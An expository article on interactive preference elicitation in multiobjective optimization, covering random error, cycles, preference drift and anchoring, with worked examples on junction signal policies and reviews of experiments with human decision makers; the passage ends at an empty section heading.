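# Noisy, inconsistent and changing preferences in interactive elicitation

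## What an interactive session records and how it can go wrong

Multiobjective optimization deals with problems whose goals conflict. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir operator who wants to irrigate fields in summer and also keep the lakeshore dry. Storing more water for irrigation raises the risk of flooding, so no way of running the dam is best for both goals. Someone has to choose a compromise, and the field calls that person the decision maker.

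Interactive elicitation is one way to find out what a decision maker wants. Software repeatedly shows the person a few possible solutions, uses their reactions to revise its estimate of their preferences, and searches for solutions that should suit them better. Researchers have built such methods for engineering design, cancer treatment planning, robot control and traffic management. The methods' weak point is that they depend on human reactions. People make mistakes, lean towards what they saw first, learn about the problem as they go, and sometimes change their minds.

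### Why ask in rounds

The simpler method of asking for the importance of each goal at the start and then optimizing once requires people to weigh trade-offs they do not yet know. *Demonstrating the Applicability of PAINT to Computationally Expensive Real-life Multiobjective Optimization* (2011) notes that a decision maker may find it hard to define preferences before seeing a feasible solution. Li and Guo (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, call the assumption of exact advance preferences unrealistic. Even someone with clear wishes may be unable to express them as numbers. Hayes and colleagues point out that an engineer who wants twice the power output cannot get it just by doubling the reward for power, because outcomes need not change in proportion to weights.

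The opposite approach is to compute the whole range of good compromises and let the decision maker pick one. This takes a lot of computing, and Quadt, Čule and colleagues (2026) add in *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* that picking a favourite from a large set is itself difficult.

Asking in rounds sits between the two. Afsar, Miettinen and Ruiz (2021), in *Assessing the Performance of Interactive Multiobjective Optimization Methods*, give two reasons for it. First, preferences are local, meaning that how much of one goal a person would give up for another depends on which solutions they are looking at. Second, the person learns during the session what is feasible and how sharply the goals conflict. Afsar and colleagues therefore split a session into a learning phase, in which the person explores and settles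 on a region of interest, and a decision phase, in which they refine their choice within that region.

Li and Guo's version of the loop has three steps. The seeding step finds an initial spread of solutions without using preferences. The elicitation step collects the decision maker's answers to questions and converts them into a form the optimizer can use. The optimization step then searches the region those answers indicate, and the last two steps alternate until a stopping rule ends the session. *Interactive multiobjective optimization from a learning perspective* (Belton, Branke and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes two kinds of learning, which happen at once in this loop. The decision maker learns about the problem while the model learns about the decision maker. Much of the difficulty in interpreting a session arises because the model is estimating preferences that the decision maker is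 still working out.

### The basic terms

In reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error how to act, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its policy value is a list of scores, one for each objective. Hayes and colleagues define each score as an expected sum of rewards over time, with later rewards discounted. One policy dominates another if it scores at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, so switching from one of them to another that scores higher on one objective means scoring lower on at least one other.

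Choosing from the front requires a utility function, which turns the list of scores into a single number for how much the decision maker likes it. A linear utility function multiplies each score by a nonnegative tradeoff weight and adds the results. The weights sum to 1.

A query is a question put to the decision maker, who is usually asked which of two solutions is better. Quadt and colleagues compare some twenty interactive evolutionary methods published since 2003, and more than half use these pairwise comparisons, because people find it far easier to say which of two things they prefer than to score each one, particularly if the scores have to stay consistent over a long series.

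The record of a session contains only the pairs shown, their order, and the decision maker's choice from each pair. Software infers the utility function from these choices, after someone has decided what general shape the function may have.

### Five policies for a junction

Suppose a city is choosing a timing plan for the signals at one junction. Five policies are on the Pareto front, each with a score for drivers and a score for pedestrians, higher being better: A (9, 2), B (8, 5), C (6, 7), D (4, 8) and E (1, 9). The software assumes a linear utility,

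utility = w × (drivers' score) + (1 − w) × (pedestrians' score),

where w is the tradeoff weight on drivers. A and B tie when 9w + 2(1 − w) = 8w + 5(1 − w). Collecting terms gives w = 3(1 − w), so w = 3/4. Above that weight A is better, below it B. The same step for B and C gives 2w = 2(1 − w), or w = 1/2; for C and D, 2w = 1 − w, or w = 1/3; and for D and E, 3w = 1 − w, or w = 1/4. These switch points fall in the same order as the policies, so every policy has a stretch of w on which it is the best of the five.

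| Policy | Drivers | Pedestrians | Best when w lies | Utility at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | above 3/4 | 6.2 |
| B | 8 | 5 | between 1/2 and 3/4 | 6.8 |
| C | 6 | 7 | between 1/3 and 1/2 | 6.4 |
| D | 4 | 8 | between 1/4 and 1/3 | 5.6 |
| E | 1 | 9 | below 1/4 | 4.2 |

The decision maker in this example has w = 0.6 and therefore prefers B. The software starts without this information, but two correct answers are enough to identify B as the best policy. "B over A" means that w is below 3/4, "B over C" means that it is above 1/2, and B is the best policy for every w between those values.

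Now suppose the decision maker says "B over A" as before, but then "C over B". The software concludes that w is below 1/2 and asks about C and D. The decision maker says "C over D", which is correct for w = 0.6, and the software concludes that w is above 1/3. The session ends with a recommendation of C, which is worth 6.4 to the decision maker, although a policy worth 6.8 was available. The record shows no inconsistency, because all three answers agree with any weight between 1/3 and 1/2.

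Some methods do not allow for such errors. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) assumes that a unique true utility function exists and that answers are given and recorded without error. Under that assumption, the answer "C over B" permanently rules out the true weight of 0.6. The assumption is convenient for developing an algorithm, but it describes real users poorly.

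### Five ways to arrive at "C over B"

The simplest explanation is random error. B is better than C by only 0.4, and on another day the same person would probably choose B. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, model every answer as a comparison of two true utilities, each with some random noise added. *Interactive Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization via Learning-to-Rank* (2022) simulates a decision maker who is more likely to pick the worse solution the closer the two are in utility. If random error is the cause, the software should treat each answer as evidence rather than proof, since further answers will tend to outweigh a mistaken one. Such mistakes also do fairly little harm as long as they happen mostly between solutions with nearly equal utility.

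Repeating questions does not correct systematic bias. Suppose the session opened with D, and the decision maker has since compared every policy with D's 8 for pedestrians. B's 5 looks like a sacrifice by comparison and C's 7 hardly does, so they choose C. They will choose C again if asked again, and each repetition raises the confidence the software assigns to a wrong weight. It helps to change the procedure, for example by running the session again from a different opening policy to see whether the choice changes.

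A third possibility is that the answer is right and the formula is wrong. Suppose the decision maker weights the scores at 0.6 and 0.4 but also adds half a point to any policy that gives pedestrians at least 6, a level the city has promised them. C then beats B by 6.9 to 6.8, and A still beats D by 6.2 to 6.1. But under the linear formula, "C over B" requires w below 1/2 and "A over D" requires w above 6/11. The decision maker has made no mistake and would give both answers again from any starting point, but no weight satisfies both, so the software needs a different family of utility functions.

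This case is not unusual, since Quadt and colleagues remark that human preferences tend to be non-linear, and only the oldest method in their comparison uses a plain weighted sum. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear weights remain ubiquitous in multi-objective reinforcement learning, and uses them too because they are simple and easy to interpret. It also notes that linear weights cannot select solutions in non-convex parts of the Pareto front, where it bends inwards. If C scored (6, 6), for example, no other policy would dominate it, yet B would beat it at every weight above 1/3 and D at every weight below 1/2. A decision maker who liked C best could not express that preference with any weight.

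The model may also lack an objective. Hayes and colleagues imagine a traffic controller with a single score for pollution. People then see on a map of the results that levels are high around a school, and the objective has to be split in two. Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts*, call an objective hidden if it matters to the decision maker but the optimizer leaves it out. They note that the decision maker may then rank a dominated solution above an undominated one, which looks irrational to anyone who sees only the modelled scores.

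A wrong utility family can also go undetected. A decision maker who judges each policy by the lower of its two scores ranks the five policies C, B, D, A, E. A linear utility with any w between 7/15 and 1/2 gives the same ranking, so it would fit the answers to all ten possible pairwise queries. The difference would show only with a new policy, such as one scoring (5, 8), which the linear utility ranks above C and the decision maker does not.

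The fourth cause is discovery. Suppose the decision maker starts with the slogan "pedestrians first" and so chooses C over B. They then consider D and E. In moving from C to D, drivers lose two points while pedestrians gain one, and in moving on to E, drivers lose another three. The decision maker hesitates, realises that drivers matter more to them than the slogan implied, and chooses B on returning to the first pair. Their weight of 0.6 has not changed, but they had not had to apply it before. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes cervical cancer treatment, where something similar may happen. A clinician may aim for more than 95% coverage of the tumour, find that such plans keep bringing the bladder dose close to its limit of 601 centigrays, and lower the target. What the clinician values need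 not have changed.

If the decision maker is learning during the session, the early answers deserve less trust than the late ones, and it helps to show the range of what is achievable before asking questions whose answers will be used. *Interactive Decomposition Multi-Objective Optimization via Progressively Learned Value Functions* (2018) imitates a learning decision maker by adding random noise that shrinks as the run proceeds. The errors rightly shrink over time, but their direction is probably wrong, because random noise scatters answers both ways while answers based on a slogan all err to the same side.

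Lastly, the preference itself may change. Suppose the decision maker correctly answers "B over C", but the city then decides to open a school beside the junction, and their w drops from 0.6 to 0.4. C is now worth 6.6 to them and B 6.2, so "C over B" is correct and will stay correct. Software that pools answers from the two periods may settle on a weight near 0.5, which the decision maker never held. It has to discard the old answers and search again. Hayes and colleagues consider this a reason to compute a whole set of policies in advance, so that a change of mind only requires switching policies, without retraining.

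Discovery and lasting change are easy to confuse. Shavarani and colleagues use "preference drift" for adjustments that often come from learning and exploring during the session, so the term covers both. The distinction may hardly matter for the next recommendation, since recent answers are the better guide in either case. It does affect what to expect afterwards. Discovery should settle down once the decision maker knows the problem, while a preference that moved because of outside events can move again, so someone has to keep checking. The person may also have had no settled preference on the point until they had to form one to answer the question.

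The record of a session may not show why two people reached different answers, as happened in a small trial with traffic engineers. Zintgraf and colleagues worked with the city of Amsterdam on one of its busiest traffic areas. They simulated 256 signal settings, scored them on 11 objectives and kept the 75 that no other setting dominated. Two experts from the municipality then searched for the best one, each using two kinds of query. They chose the same setting when they ranked settings in a growing list, but different ones when they compared settings two at a time, after 22 and 20 queries. The difference could have come from random error, from the influence of the settings each expert saw first, or from practice, since one did the pairwise session first and the other did it second. With two people and one session of each kind per person, there is too little data to tell which explanation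 is right.

Experiments with stand-ins for people cannot fill this gap. Afsar and colleagues reviewed 48 experiments on interactive methods and found that 30 used human decision makers. Of those 30, 18 used only one person, often an author of the paper acting the part. Most of the experiments without human decision makers used a utility function instead. Afsar and colleagues warn that such a function does not necessarily reproduce anchoring, other cognitive biases or the preference changes that come with learning.

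## How often people contradict themselves in interactive sessions

In one experiment, reported in *Choice Behavior in Interactive Multiple-Criteria Decision Making*, Korhonen, Moskowitz and Wallenius (1990) asked 72 management students in Helsinki to choose a washing machine and then a home, and recorded their choices along the way. About a third of the students contradicted themselves on the washing machines and nearly a fifth on the homes, although an average session lasted only about two rounds.

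### Washing machines and homes

The first problem offered 33 washing machines, which differed in price, washing time and electricity use. The second offered 43 real homes from a Helsinki newspaper, which differed in price, location, floor area, number of rooms and condition. The students had used this kind of software before and received extra credit for taking part. Many were looking for an apartment, and the experimenters promised them more details about whichever home they chose, so the students had some reason to choose carefully.

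Every student started from the same machine, number 14, which costs $534, takes 61 minutes and uses 1.4 kWh. The student entered an aspiration level (the score they wanted) for each criterion. The software then searched from the current machine towards those levels and showed the undominated machines it found. The student picked a favourite, which became the current machine, and either set new levels or stopped. This method assumes only that people prefer better scores to worse ones, and no choice removes an option from later rounds. A method that discards options ruled out by its fitted utility function would give people far fewer chances to contradict themselves.

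Two of the sessions show what Korhonen and colleagues counted as a cycle. Student 1 first chose machine 7 from machines 14, 7, 8, 31, 17, 27 and 32. The next list held 7, 6, 27 and 32, and the student made a late pick, choosing 32 after passing it over a round earlier. Machine 32 is $78 cheaper than machine 7 and uses slightly less electricity, but takes 11 minutes longer. Student 53 chose 7, then 8 over 7, stayed with 8 for a round, and then made a return, going back to 7 with both on the screen. If each choice expresses a real preference, no utility function of any shape fits either session.

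For the washing machines, 21 students made late picks and 2 made returns, together 32% of the students. For the homes, the counts were 12 and 1, or 18%. Late picks were more common partly because they can happen in two rounds, while a return takes at least three, and sessions averaged only 1.9 rounds for the machines and 2.3 for the homes. Students who stopped after one round could not cycle, so the percentages understate how readily people reverse themselves when they get the chance. In the home problem, only 45 students completed enough rounds for a later analysis. If all 13 who cycled were among them, the rate in that group was 29%.

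Two of the three researchers suspected that the students had not taken the task seriously. They tried the software themselves, and they cycled too.

Only six students cycled in both problems. If cycling on machines had been unrelated to cycling on homes, about four of the 23 machine cyclers would have cycled on homes as well, and the difference between four and six is too small to mean much. Korhonen and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence of a typical "cycle-maker", though a mild personal tendency could easily go undetected in a sample this small. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) similarly found, in a study of 1,055 people, that those who chose consistently between risky options in an experiment were not necessarily consistent in their supermarket purchases.

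### What could make someone reverse a choice

The students may have been indifferent between some of the machines. They had to name one favourite, so someone who liked machines 7 and 32 equally might pick one the first time and the other the next, and be no worse off. Korhonen and colleagues accept that late picks would then matter less. They reply that the psychologist Amos Tversky showed in 1969 that people violate consistency in predictable and persistent ways, which indifference would not explain. But that evidence comes from other experiments, and they agree that the question needs more analysis.

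The students may instead have been exploring. Their choices weren't binding, so they could pick a machine just to see what came next. The researchers doubt this because the sessions were so short, but that is not very convincing, since looking around once and then deciding takes exactly two rounds. The researchers also lacked the data to compare session lengths between students who cycled and those who did not.

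Their own explanation is that people judge each option by how it differs from the current one. In Tversky's additive difference model, a person compares two options one objective at a time, turns each difference into a subjective value, and adds up the values:

Φ(x − r) = φ₁(x₁ − r₁) + … + φₚ(xₚ − rₚ).

Here r is the current option, x is the alternative, and the person switches to x if the sum is positive. If every φ is a straight line through zero, this is a weighted sum again and cycles are impossible, but a curved φ makes them possible.

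For example, suppose a decision maker comparing the junction policies counts drivers' points at face value, but counts a difference of 1, 2 or 3 points for pedestrians as 2.5, 3 or 3.5. From B (8, 5) to C (6, 7), drivers lose 2 and pedestrians gain 2, which counts as 3, so the decision maker prefers C. From C to D (4, 8), drivers lose 2 and pedestrians gain 1, which counts as 2.5, so they prefer D. But from D back to B, drivers gain 4 and pedestrians lose 3, which counts as only 3.5, so they prefer B. These preferences form a cycle without any random error, because two small gains for pedestrians count for more separately than together.

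Tversky developed prospect theory with Daniel Kahneman. Their 1992 paper, *Advances in Prospect Theory*, names its two principles as diminishing sensitivity, where each further point counts for less, and loss aversion, where a loss weighs more than an equal gain. Suppose the decision maker with weights of 0.6 on drivers and 0.4 on pedestrians counts losses double. If B is the current option, moving to C gains 0.8 and loses 2.4, so they stay with B. If C is the current option, moving to B gains 1.2 and loses 1.6, so they stay with C. The same person answers "B over C" or "C over B" depending on which option is current.

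However, loss aversion alone cannot make anyone's choices cycle within one session. Over a full cycle, the gains and losses on each objective cancel out. If losses weigh more, the total is negative, so at least one of the moves must have looked bad. Loss aversion alone does not explain Student 1's late pick either. If machine 32's savings justified 11 extra minutes when the student had machine 7, they justified them just as well when the student had machine 14. Both the cycles and the late pick must therefore depend on curvature. In Korhonen and colleagues' numerical example, the cycle depends on a square-root curve for one criterion, and losses weigh only 7.5% more than gains. Once losses weigh over 50% more, nobody in the example moves from any starting point.

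The researchers also checked whether a loss-averse model without curvature could fit the home choices of the 45 students with enough rounds. It fitted 39 of them, but a plain weighted sum would also have fitted 19 of those 39. This support is weaker than it looks, because the check compared each chosen home only with the current one, not with the rest of the list. For Student 1, it would have kept "7 over 14" and "32 over 7" but dropped "7 over 32", so the contradiction would have disappeared.

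In two later classroom experiments, reported in *Testing Prospect Theory in a Deterministic Multiple Criteria Decision-Making Environment* (1993), people compared condominiums for sale two at a time instead of working through long lists. A prospect model explained their preferences better than a traditional value model did. Salminen (1992) had also found support for prospect theory in *Descriptive and prescriptive modelling of preferences*, and warned that people may be unable to consistently supply the information that value-function methods need. The prospect model may fit better partly just because weighing gains and losses separately gives it more ways to match the data.

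The weighted sum predicts choices rather well. *Road to robust prediction of choices in deterministic MCDM* used students' first ten choices between apartments to predict their next ten. Estimating linear weights worked best of the five methods, and the chance of a correct prediction was only 0.1 lower for students whose choices did not fit a linear utility.

### Asking the same question twice

The remaining possible explanation is random error. The 1990 experiment could not measure it because it never deliberately repeated a question, but more recent studies have.

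Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, reran eight political science surveys in which people choose between two invented profiles, such as candidates, immigrants or housing developments. Each of 3,289 respondents answered five such questions and then got the first one again, with the left and right profiles swapped. On average, 77% gave the same answer, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. None of the 9,472 respondents across all the team's surveys reported noticing a repeat. In a separate survey with a gap of about a week, agreement was 79.5%, so the inconsistency does not seem to come mainly from people slowly changing their minds. Agreement was higher for ordinary single-issue questions, at 87% to 97%.

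If errors are independent and equally likely in both answers, an agreement rate of 77% implies that about 13% of answers are wrong, rather than 23%. Two answers differ when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2τ(1 − τ) if each is wrong with probability τ. Setting that to 0.23 gives τ of about 0.13.

Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, found almost the same rate across 53 surveys, in which 23.0% of respondents changed their answer. They argue that much of this comes from randomness in human decision making, which better wording will not remove. In one experiment, they told respondents that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better one, then asked them to vote in four separate races. The best strategy was to choose A every time, but 45% did not do so. Those respondents did not seem indifferent between the candidates, though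 some may have split their votes as a hedge.

People contradict themselves more often when two options are nearly tied. The appendix to *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* reports about 20% instability when two candidates differed on every attribute, and more when they were nearly identical. Indifference could still explain some of that 20%, because two very different candidates can be equally attractive. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measures near ties better. In that study, 404 people chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, with six of the comparisons repeated twice per session over three to five sessions. People were most consistent when one patient was ahead on seven of the eight features, and much less consistent when the features were more evenly split between the two. They were also less consistent when a model of their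 other choices rated the two patients about equally.

In the kidney study, people who repeated their answers more reliably also tended to have decision models that stayed more similar from session to session, with a correlation of 0.65. So some people may be "cycle-makers" within one kind of task, even if the trait does not carry over to another.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports the lowest agreement, from a small check in which ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot replies again after three days. Judgements of "slightly better" were so unreliable that the researchers dropped them from their model tests.

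| Study | What people compared | Gap | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clayton and colleagues | Profiles from eight political surveys | Moments | 77% |
| Clayton and colleagues | Political candidates | About a week | 79.5% |
| Jenke and King | Mostly pairs of profiles, 53 surveys | Within one survey | 77% |
| Keswani and colleagues | Kidney patients | Moments to two weeks | 80–94% matched the person's usual answer |
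| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Chatbot replies | Three days | 68% |

The kidney figures understate how often people contradict themselves, because they measure agreement with each person's most frequent answer. If someone departs from that answer 20% of the time, two of their answers to the same question will conflict about 32% of the time.

The 1990 cycles look unremarkable next to these numbers. Most students had one or two chances to reverse an earlier choice, and if people flip on roughly a quarter of repeated questions, random error alone could produce rates like 18% and 32%. But people may choose between washing machines less or more consistently than between political candidates, so this does not prove that random error caused the cycles.

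People can appear much more consistent than this when their answers are compared only with others from the same session. *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (2026) used an adaptive survey in which respondents chose between pairs of publication venues. Only 3.3% of the choices contradicted the ranking inferred for that respondent, and 55.7% of respondents never contradicted theirs. But each ranking was inferred from those same choices, so these figures can miss a wrong answer that is consistent with the rest, as in the junction example.

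### What a quick finish means

The students' software did not test whether a solution was the best available. A session ended when the student no longer wanted to change the aspiration levels. Student 1 stopped after seeing 8 of the 22 undominated washing machines, and one of the other 14 might have suited them better.

In a later textbook, Korhonen and Wallenius discuss premature stopping and separate behavioural convergence, where the person stops, from mathematical convergence, where the procedure settles on an optimum. The 1990 paper attributes the quick finishes to prospect theory rather than tiredness. Once a solution is the current one, every undominated alternative is worse on some criterion, and that loss weighs more heavily than an equal gain. The decision maker who counts losses double would stop at C and look content, although their weights favour B. A student who had found the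 best machine would have stopped in the same way. All the students started from the same machine, with the best value on each criterion filled in as the default aspiration level. Korhonen and colleagues say their data cannot show whether that default influenced the final choices.

A quick finish can also be misleading if the method assumes the wrong utility function. In the washing machine problem, 42 of the 72 students ended with a machine that no set of linear weights would rank first. For the homes, the same was true of only 4 of 71 final choices. A method that assumes linear weights might have finished just as quickly, but it could not have recommended any of these machines or homes.

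The short sessions do show how little patience people have. Korhonen and colleagues conclude that decision makers will not sit through fifty rounds to reach a good solution, so a procedure has to make good progress in the first few. That leaves little room for mistakes, because if each answer has a 13% chance of being wrong, about one session in four will contain an error after two answers.

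## Anchoring on the first solutions shown

All the students in the 1990 washing-machine experiment started from the same machine, so their choices cannot show whether a different starting machine would have changed the outcome. Lahtinen and Hämäläinen (2016), in *Path Dependence in Operational Research*, trace the idea of anchoring on the initial point in multi-criteria optimization to a 1984 work by French.

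### How a start can pull the final choice

Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, define anchoring bias as relying heavily on an initial piece of information and adjusting too little from it. In the classic demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) gave people five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 2,250 among people who saw the problem written as 8 × 7 × 6 and so on, and 512 among those who saw 1 × 2 × 3 and so on. The right answer is 40,320, so both groups adjusted far too little, and the group whose first few numbers had the smaller product gave the lower estimate. *The effects on anchoring of increasing quantities of disconfirming evidence* (2019) cites earlier research suggesting that people adjust until they are "close enough" and then stop considering new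 information. Similarly, a decision maker who starts at policy D and wants more for drivers might move to C and stop there.

Loss aversion can produce the same result in someone who considers every option. Suppose the decision maker who counts losses double, and so stays with B or C, whichever is current, sees all five junction policies at once. From E, moving to C gains 3.0 and loses 1.6, while moving to B gains 4.2 and loses 3.2. C has the better balance, so they end there, as they also do from D. From A, moving to B gains 1.2 and loses 1.2, so they have no reason to leave. The same person can therefore end at A, B or C depending on where the session started.

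The starting solution can affect the result even for someone with no bias, if the software offers only nearby solutions. A decision maker who weighs gains and losses equally, starts at E and sees only the next policy along would move to D, then C, then B. But the students in the washing-machine experiment stopped after about two rounds on average. Someone who stopped after two moves would end at C from E, but would reach B from A in one move. On a front with hundreds of solutions, the decision maker needs more moves and each one changes the utility less, which makes a wrong answer more likely along the way.

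Showing solutions from all over the front would fix the local search, but it would not help the loss-averse decision maker.

### Two search methods, one with a fixed start

Buchanan and Corner (1997), in *The effects of anchoring in interactive multiple criteria decision making solution methods*, tested how the starting point affects interactive sessions. People solved a problem with three objectives and a continuous range of solutions, using the Zionts–Wallenius method and a free search method.

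Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, describe the problem as production scheduling and explain how the two methods differ. The Zionts–Wallenius method always has a current solution. The person chooses among directions for improving it, the method moves to a new solution, and the session ends when none of the directions appeals to the person. In free search, the person explores the solutions directly, with no fixed starting point.

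In the junction example, a method of the first kind might start at policy D and ask whether the decision maker would give up one point for pedestrians to gain two for drivers. Every such question describes a loss from the current policy, and the session ends once the decision maker has refused every trade. Insufficient adjustment, loss aversion and local search can all affect the result. In a free search, the decision maker could immediately ask for a policy that scores 8 for drivers and see B, without first settling on D or C.

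The starting point significantly affected the outcome under the Zionts–Wallenius method but not under free search. Buchanan and Corner hypothesise that the structure of a method strongly affects how much it anchors people.

That is plausible, but a non-significant result does not show that free search avoided anchoring or that the methods differed. Suppose the starting point shifted the outcome by 10 units under one method and by 6 under the other, each with a standard error of 4. Only the first shift would be significant, yet the difference between them would be 4 with a standard error of almost 6, which could easily be chance. Showing that structure matters requires testing that difference directly.

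In a free search, people may also have an anchor that the experimenter did not supply. Sun and colleagues distinguish external anchors, such as a price tag, from internal ones, such as a remembered price, and note that people often find their own anchors more credible. The first solution someone tries in a free search could be an internal anchor. An experiment that varies only the starting solution people are given would miss its effect.

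### Suggested values and the shape of a value function

More recent experiments examined single questions instead of whole sessions, which makes the anchoring effect easier to measure. One examined value functions, which convert the score on a single objective into a value between 0 and 1 before any weighting.

Analysts often construct these functions by midvalue splitting. For rents between 700 and 1,500 euros, the person looks for the rent x at which a drop from 1,500 to x is worth as much to them as a further drop from x to 700. That rent gets the value 0.5. Splitting each half in the same way gives the points for 0.25 and 0.75. The analyst normally begins by proposing an x, which may become an anchor.

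In a 2025 experiment, Sun and colleagues randomly assigned 320 people to five groups. The low group answered questions about rents of 860 and 1,020 euros, and the high group answered questions about 1,340 and 1,180. Two counter-anchor groups considered both 860 and 1,340, in opposite orders, and the last group got no suggestion. Everyone then named their own midvalue, and did the same for a commute of between 5 and 20 kilometres.

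| Suggested values | Midvalue, rent | Midvalue, commute | Value of a test apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Low, then high | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| High, then low | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| High | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

The midvalues are fractions of the range, with 0 at its lowest number. For rent, the high and low groups differed by 0.07, or about 56 euros on the full range. This is a medium-sized effect of 0.59 standard deviations. The opening suggestions were 480 euros apart, so people's adjustments removed most of the gap. For the commute, the groups differed by 0.42 standard deviations.

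The shift also changed the rest of the curve. Midvalue splitting includes a check in which the respondent judges whether the step from 0.25 to 0.5 is worth as much as the step from 0.5 to 0.75. This check offers little protection against anchoring, because all the points can shift together and remain consistent.

The last column of the table concerns an apartment that participants had earlier adjusted until they liked it as much as two others. The design fixed the value of those two at 0.5, so participants should have valued this one at 0.5 as well. Its average value was above 0.5 in every group, even the one without suggestions, so something other than the suggested values was also distorting the results. Still, 82% of the high group valued it above 0.5, compared with 51% of the low group.

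Sun and colleagues conclude that counter-anchoring and leaving out the anchor both work. The rent results support this, since all three groups landed between the extremes. For the commute, though, the counter-anchor groups came out level with the low group or slightly below it.

The group without suggestions was also close to the low group on both attributes. If its answers are the baseline, the high suggestion caused nearly all the bias, and adding a low suggestion removed only half to two thirds of that bias for rent. Suggesting nothing worked at least as well as giving both suggestions and took less effort. But nobody knows the participants' true midvalues, and people without a suggestion may have used their own anchors.

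### Weights from tradeoff questions

The 2026 experiment dealt with attribute weights. In the Tradeoff procedure, a person starts with their most important attribute at its worst level and improves it until the improvement is worth as much as taking another attribute from worst to best. Someone who cares most about rent might say how far it would have to fall from 1,500 euros to be worth as much as cutting the commute from 15 kilometres to 5. If that fall has a value of 0.4 on the rent scale, the weight of the commute is 0.4 times the weight of rent.

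The adjustment begins at the worst level, so a person who adjusts too little names too small a cut in rent, and the commute gets too little weight. Analysts can also build the questions around the least important attribute, for example by asking what cut in the commute would be worth the same as having the shops 100 metres away instead of 500. Here, adjusting too little gives the commute too much weight, because a small cut in it seems to match the whole improvement in shopping distance. The best–worst tradeoff method uses both sets of questions and fits one set of weights to all the answers, in the hope that the errors offset each other.

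Sun and colleagues collected answers from 336 people, using the same questionnaire and recruits as the 2025 study. They calculated three sets of weights for each person, one from the questions about the most important attribute, one from those about the least important, and one from the combined method. The average weights for the attribute of middling importance were 0.272, 0.331 and 0.299, respectively. Those for the most important attribute were 0.592, 0.553 and 0.581.

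These averages are fairly close, but for one participant the weight of the middle attribute differed by 0.66 between the two sets of questions. When the researchers used the weights to rank five simulated apartments, the rankings from the two sets had an average Kendall correlation of 0.69, where 1 means identical rankings. On average, about one and a half of the ten pairs of apartments changed order.

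The experiment is weaker evidence for the remedy than it looks. Each participant made only three of these judgements, and the combined weights come from the same three judgements as the others. The combined weights mostly fall between the others, but this is largely due to arithmetic and does not show that considering both sides changed anyone's thinking. The starting level was also the same for every participant. The researchers inferred anchoring from the direction in which the weights moved, and another bias would move them the same way.

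### How the order of steps changes the result in even swaps

That other bias appears in *Path dependence and biases in the even swaps decision analysis method* (Lahtinen and Hämäläinen, 2016). Even swaps is a way of choosing between alternatives without weighting the objectives. The decision maker changes one alternative's score on an objective to equal another's, and compensates with an equally valuable change to its score on a second objective. The decision maker removes an objective once the alternatives are equal on it, and removes alternatives that have become dominated, until one alternative remains.

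Suppose the decision maker who counts losses double has to choose between B (8, 5) and C (6, 7). One path lowers B's score for drivers from 8 to 6. The loss counts as 2.4, so offsetting it takes 6 extra points for pedestrians. B becomes (6, 11) and beats C. The other path raises C's score for drivers from 6 to 8. The gain counts as 1.2, and giving up only 1.5 points for pedestrians cancels it. C becomes (8, 5.5) and beats B. Without loss aversion, B would have become (6, 8) on the first path and C would have become (8, 4) on the second, so B would have won both times.

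Lahtinen and Hämäläinen found in an experiment that different paths systematically led people to different choices. They attribute this to loss aversion and to scale compatibility, or "measuring stick bias", which means that people give extra weight to the attribute in which they state their answer. For example, if people are asked how much money would make up for a longer commute, money is the measuring stick, so they give it extra weight.

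Measuring stick bias could also explain the results of the 2026 tradeoff experiment. In the first set of questions, rent is the measuring stick and would gain weight relative to the commute. In the other set, the commute is the measuring stick and would gain weight relative to the shops. Anchoring on the worst level predicts the same shifts, so the data cannot separate the two explanations.

Biases that build up along one path can cancel out along another. Lahtinen and Hämäläinen give the example of three equally important attributes and a person whose bias doubles the weight of whichever attribute is used as the measuring stick. Measuring the second attribute against the first and the third against the second gives weights of 4 : 2 : 1. If the person also measures the first against the third, the comparisons form a circle and the estimate returns to 1 : 1 : 1. The biases cancel exactly only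 if they are equally strong in each comparison.

In *A Systemic Perspective on Bias Mitigation in Decision Analysis*, Lahtinen, Hämäläinen and Jenytin simulated even swaps by decision makers with both biases, adding random errors in half the settings. A standard version, with one real alternative as the fixed reference, gave the unbiased result in 86% of cases. Using an invented reference with middling scores raised this to 92%. The best version reached 98% by adding an irrelevant attribute as the measuring stick and restarting partway with fewer alternatives, but it took about twice as many swaps. Real people may not have exactly the biases that the remedies target, as the simulated decision makers did.

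An invented reference would also help at the junction. If the loss-averse decision maker judges B and C against (7, 6), the point halfway between them, B scores −0.2 and C scores −0.8, so they choose B.

### Starting from a poor solution

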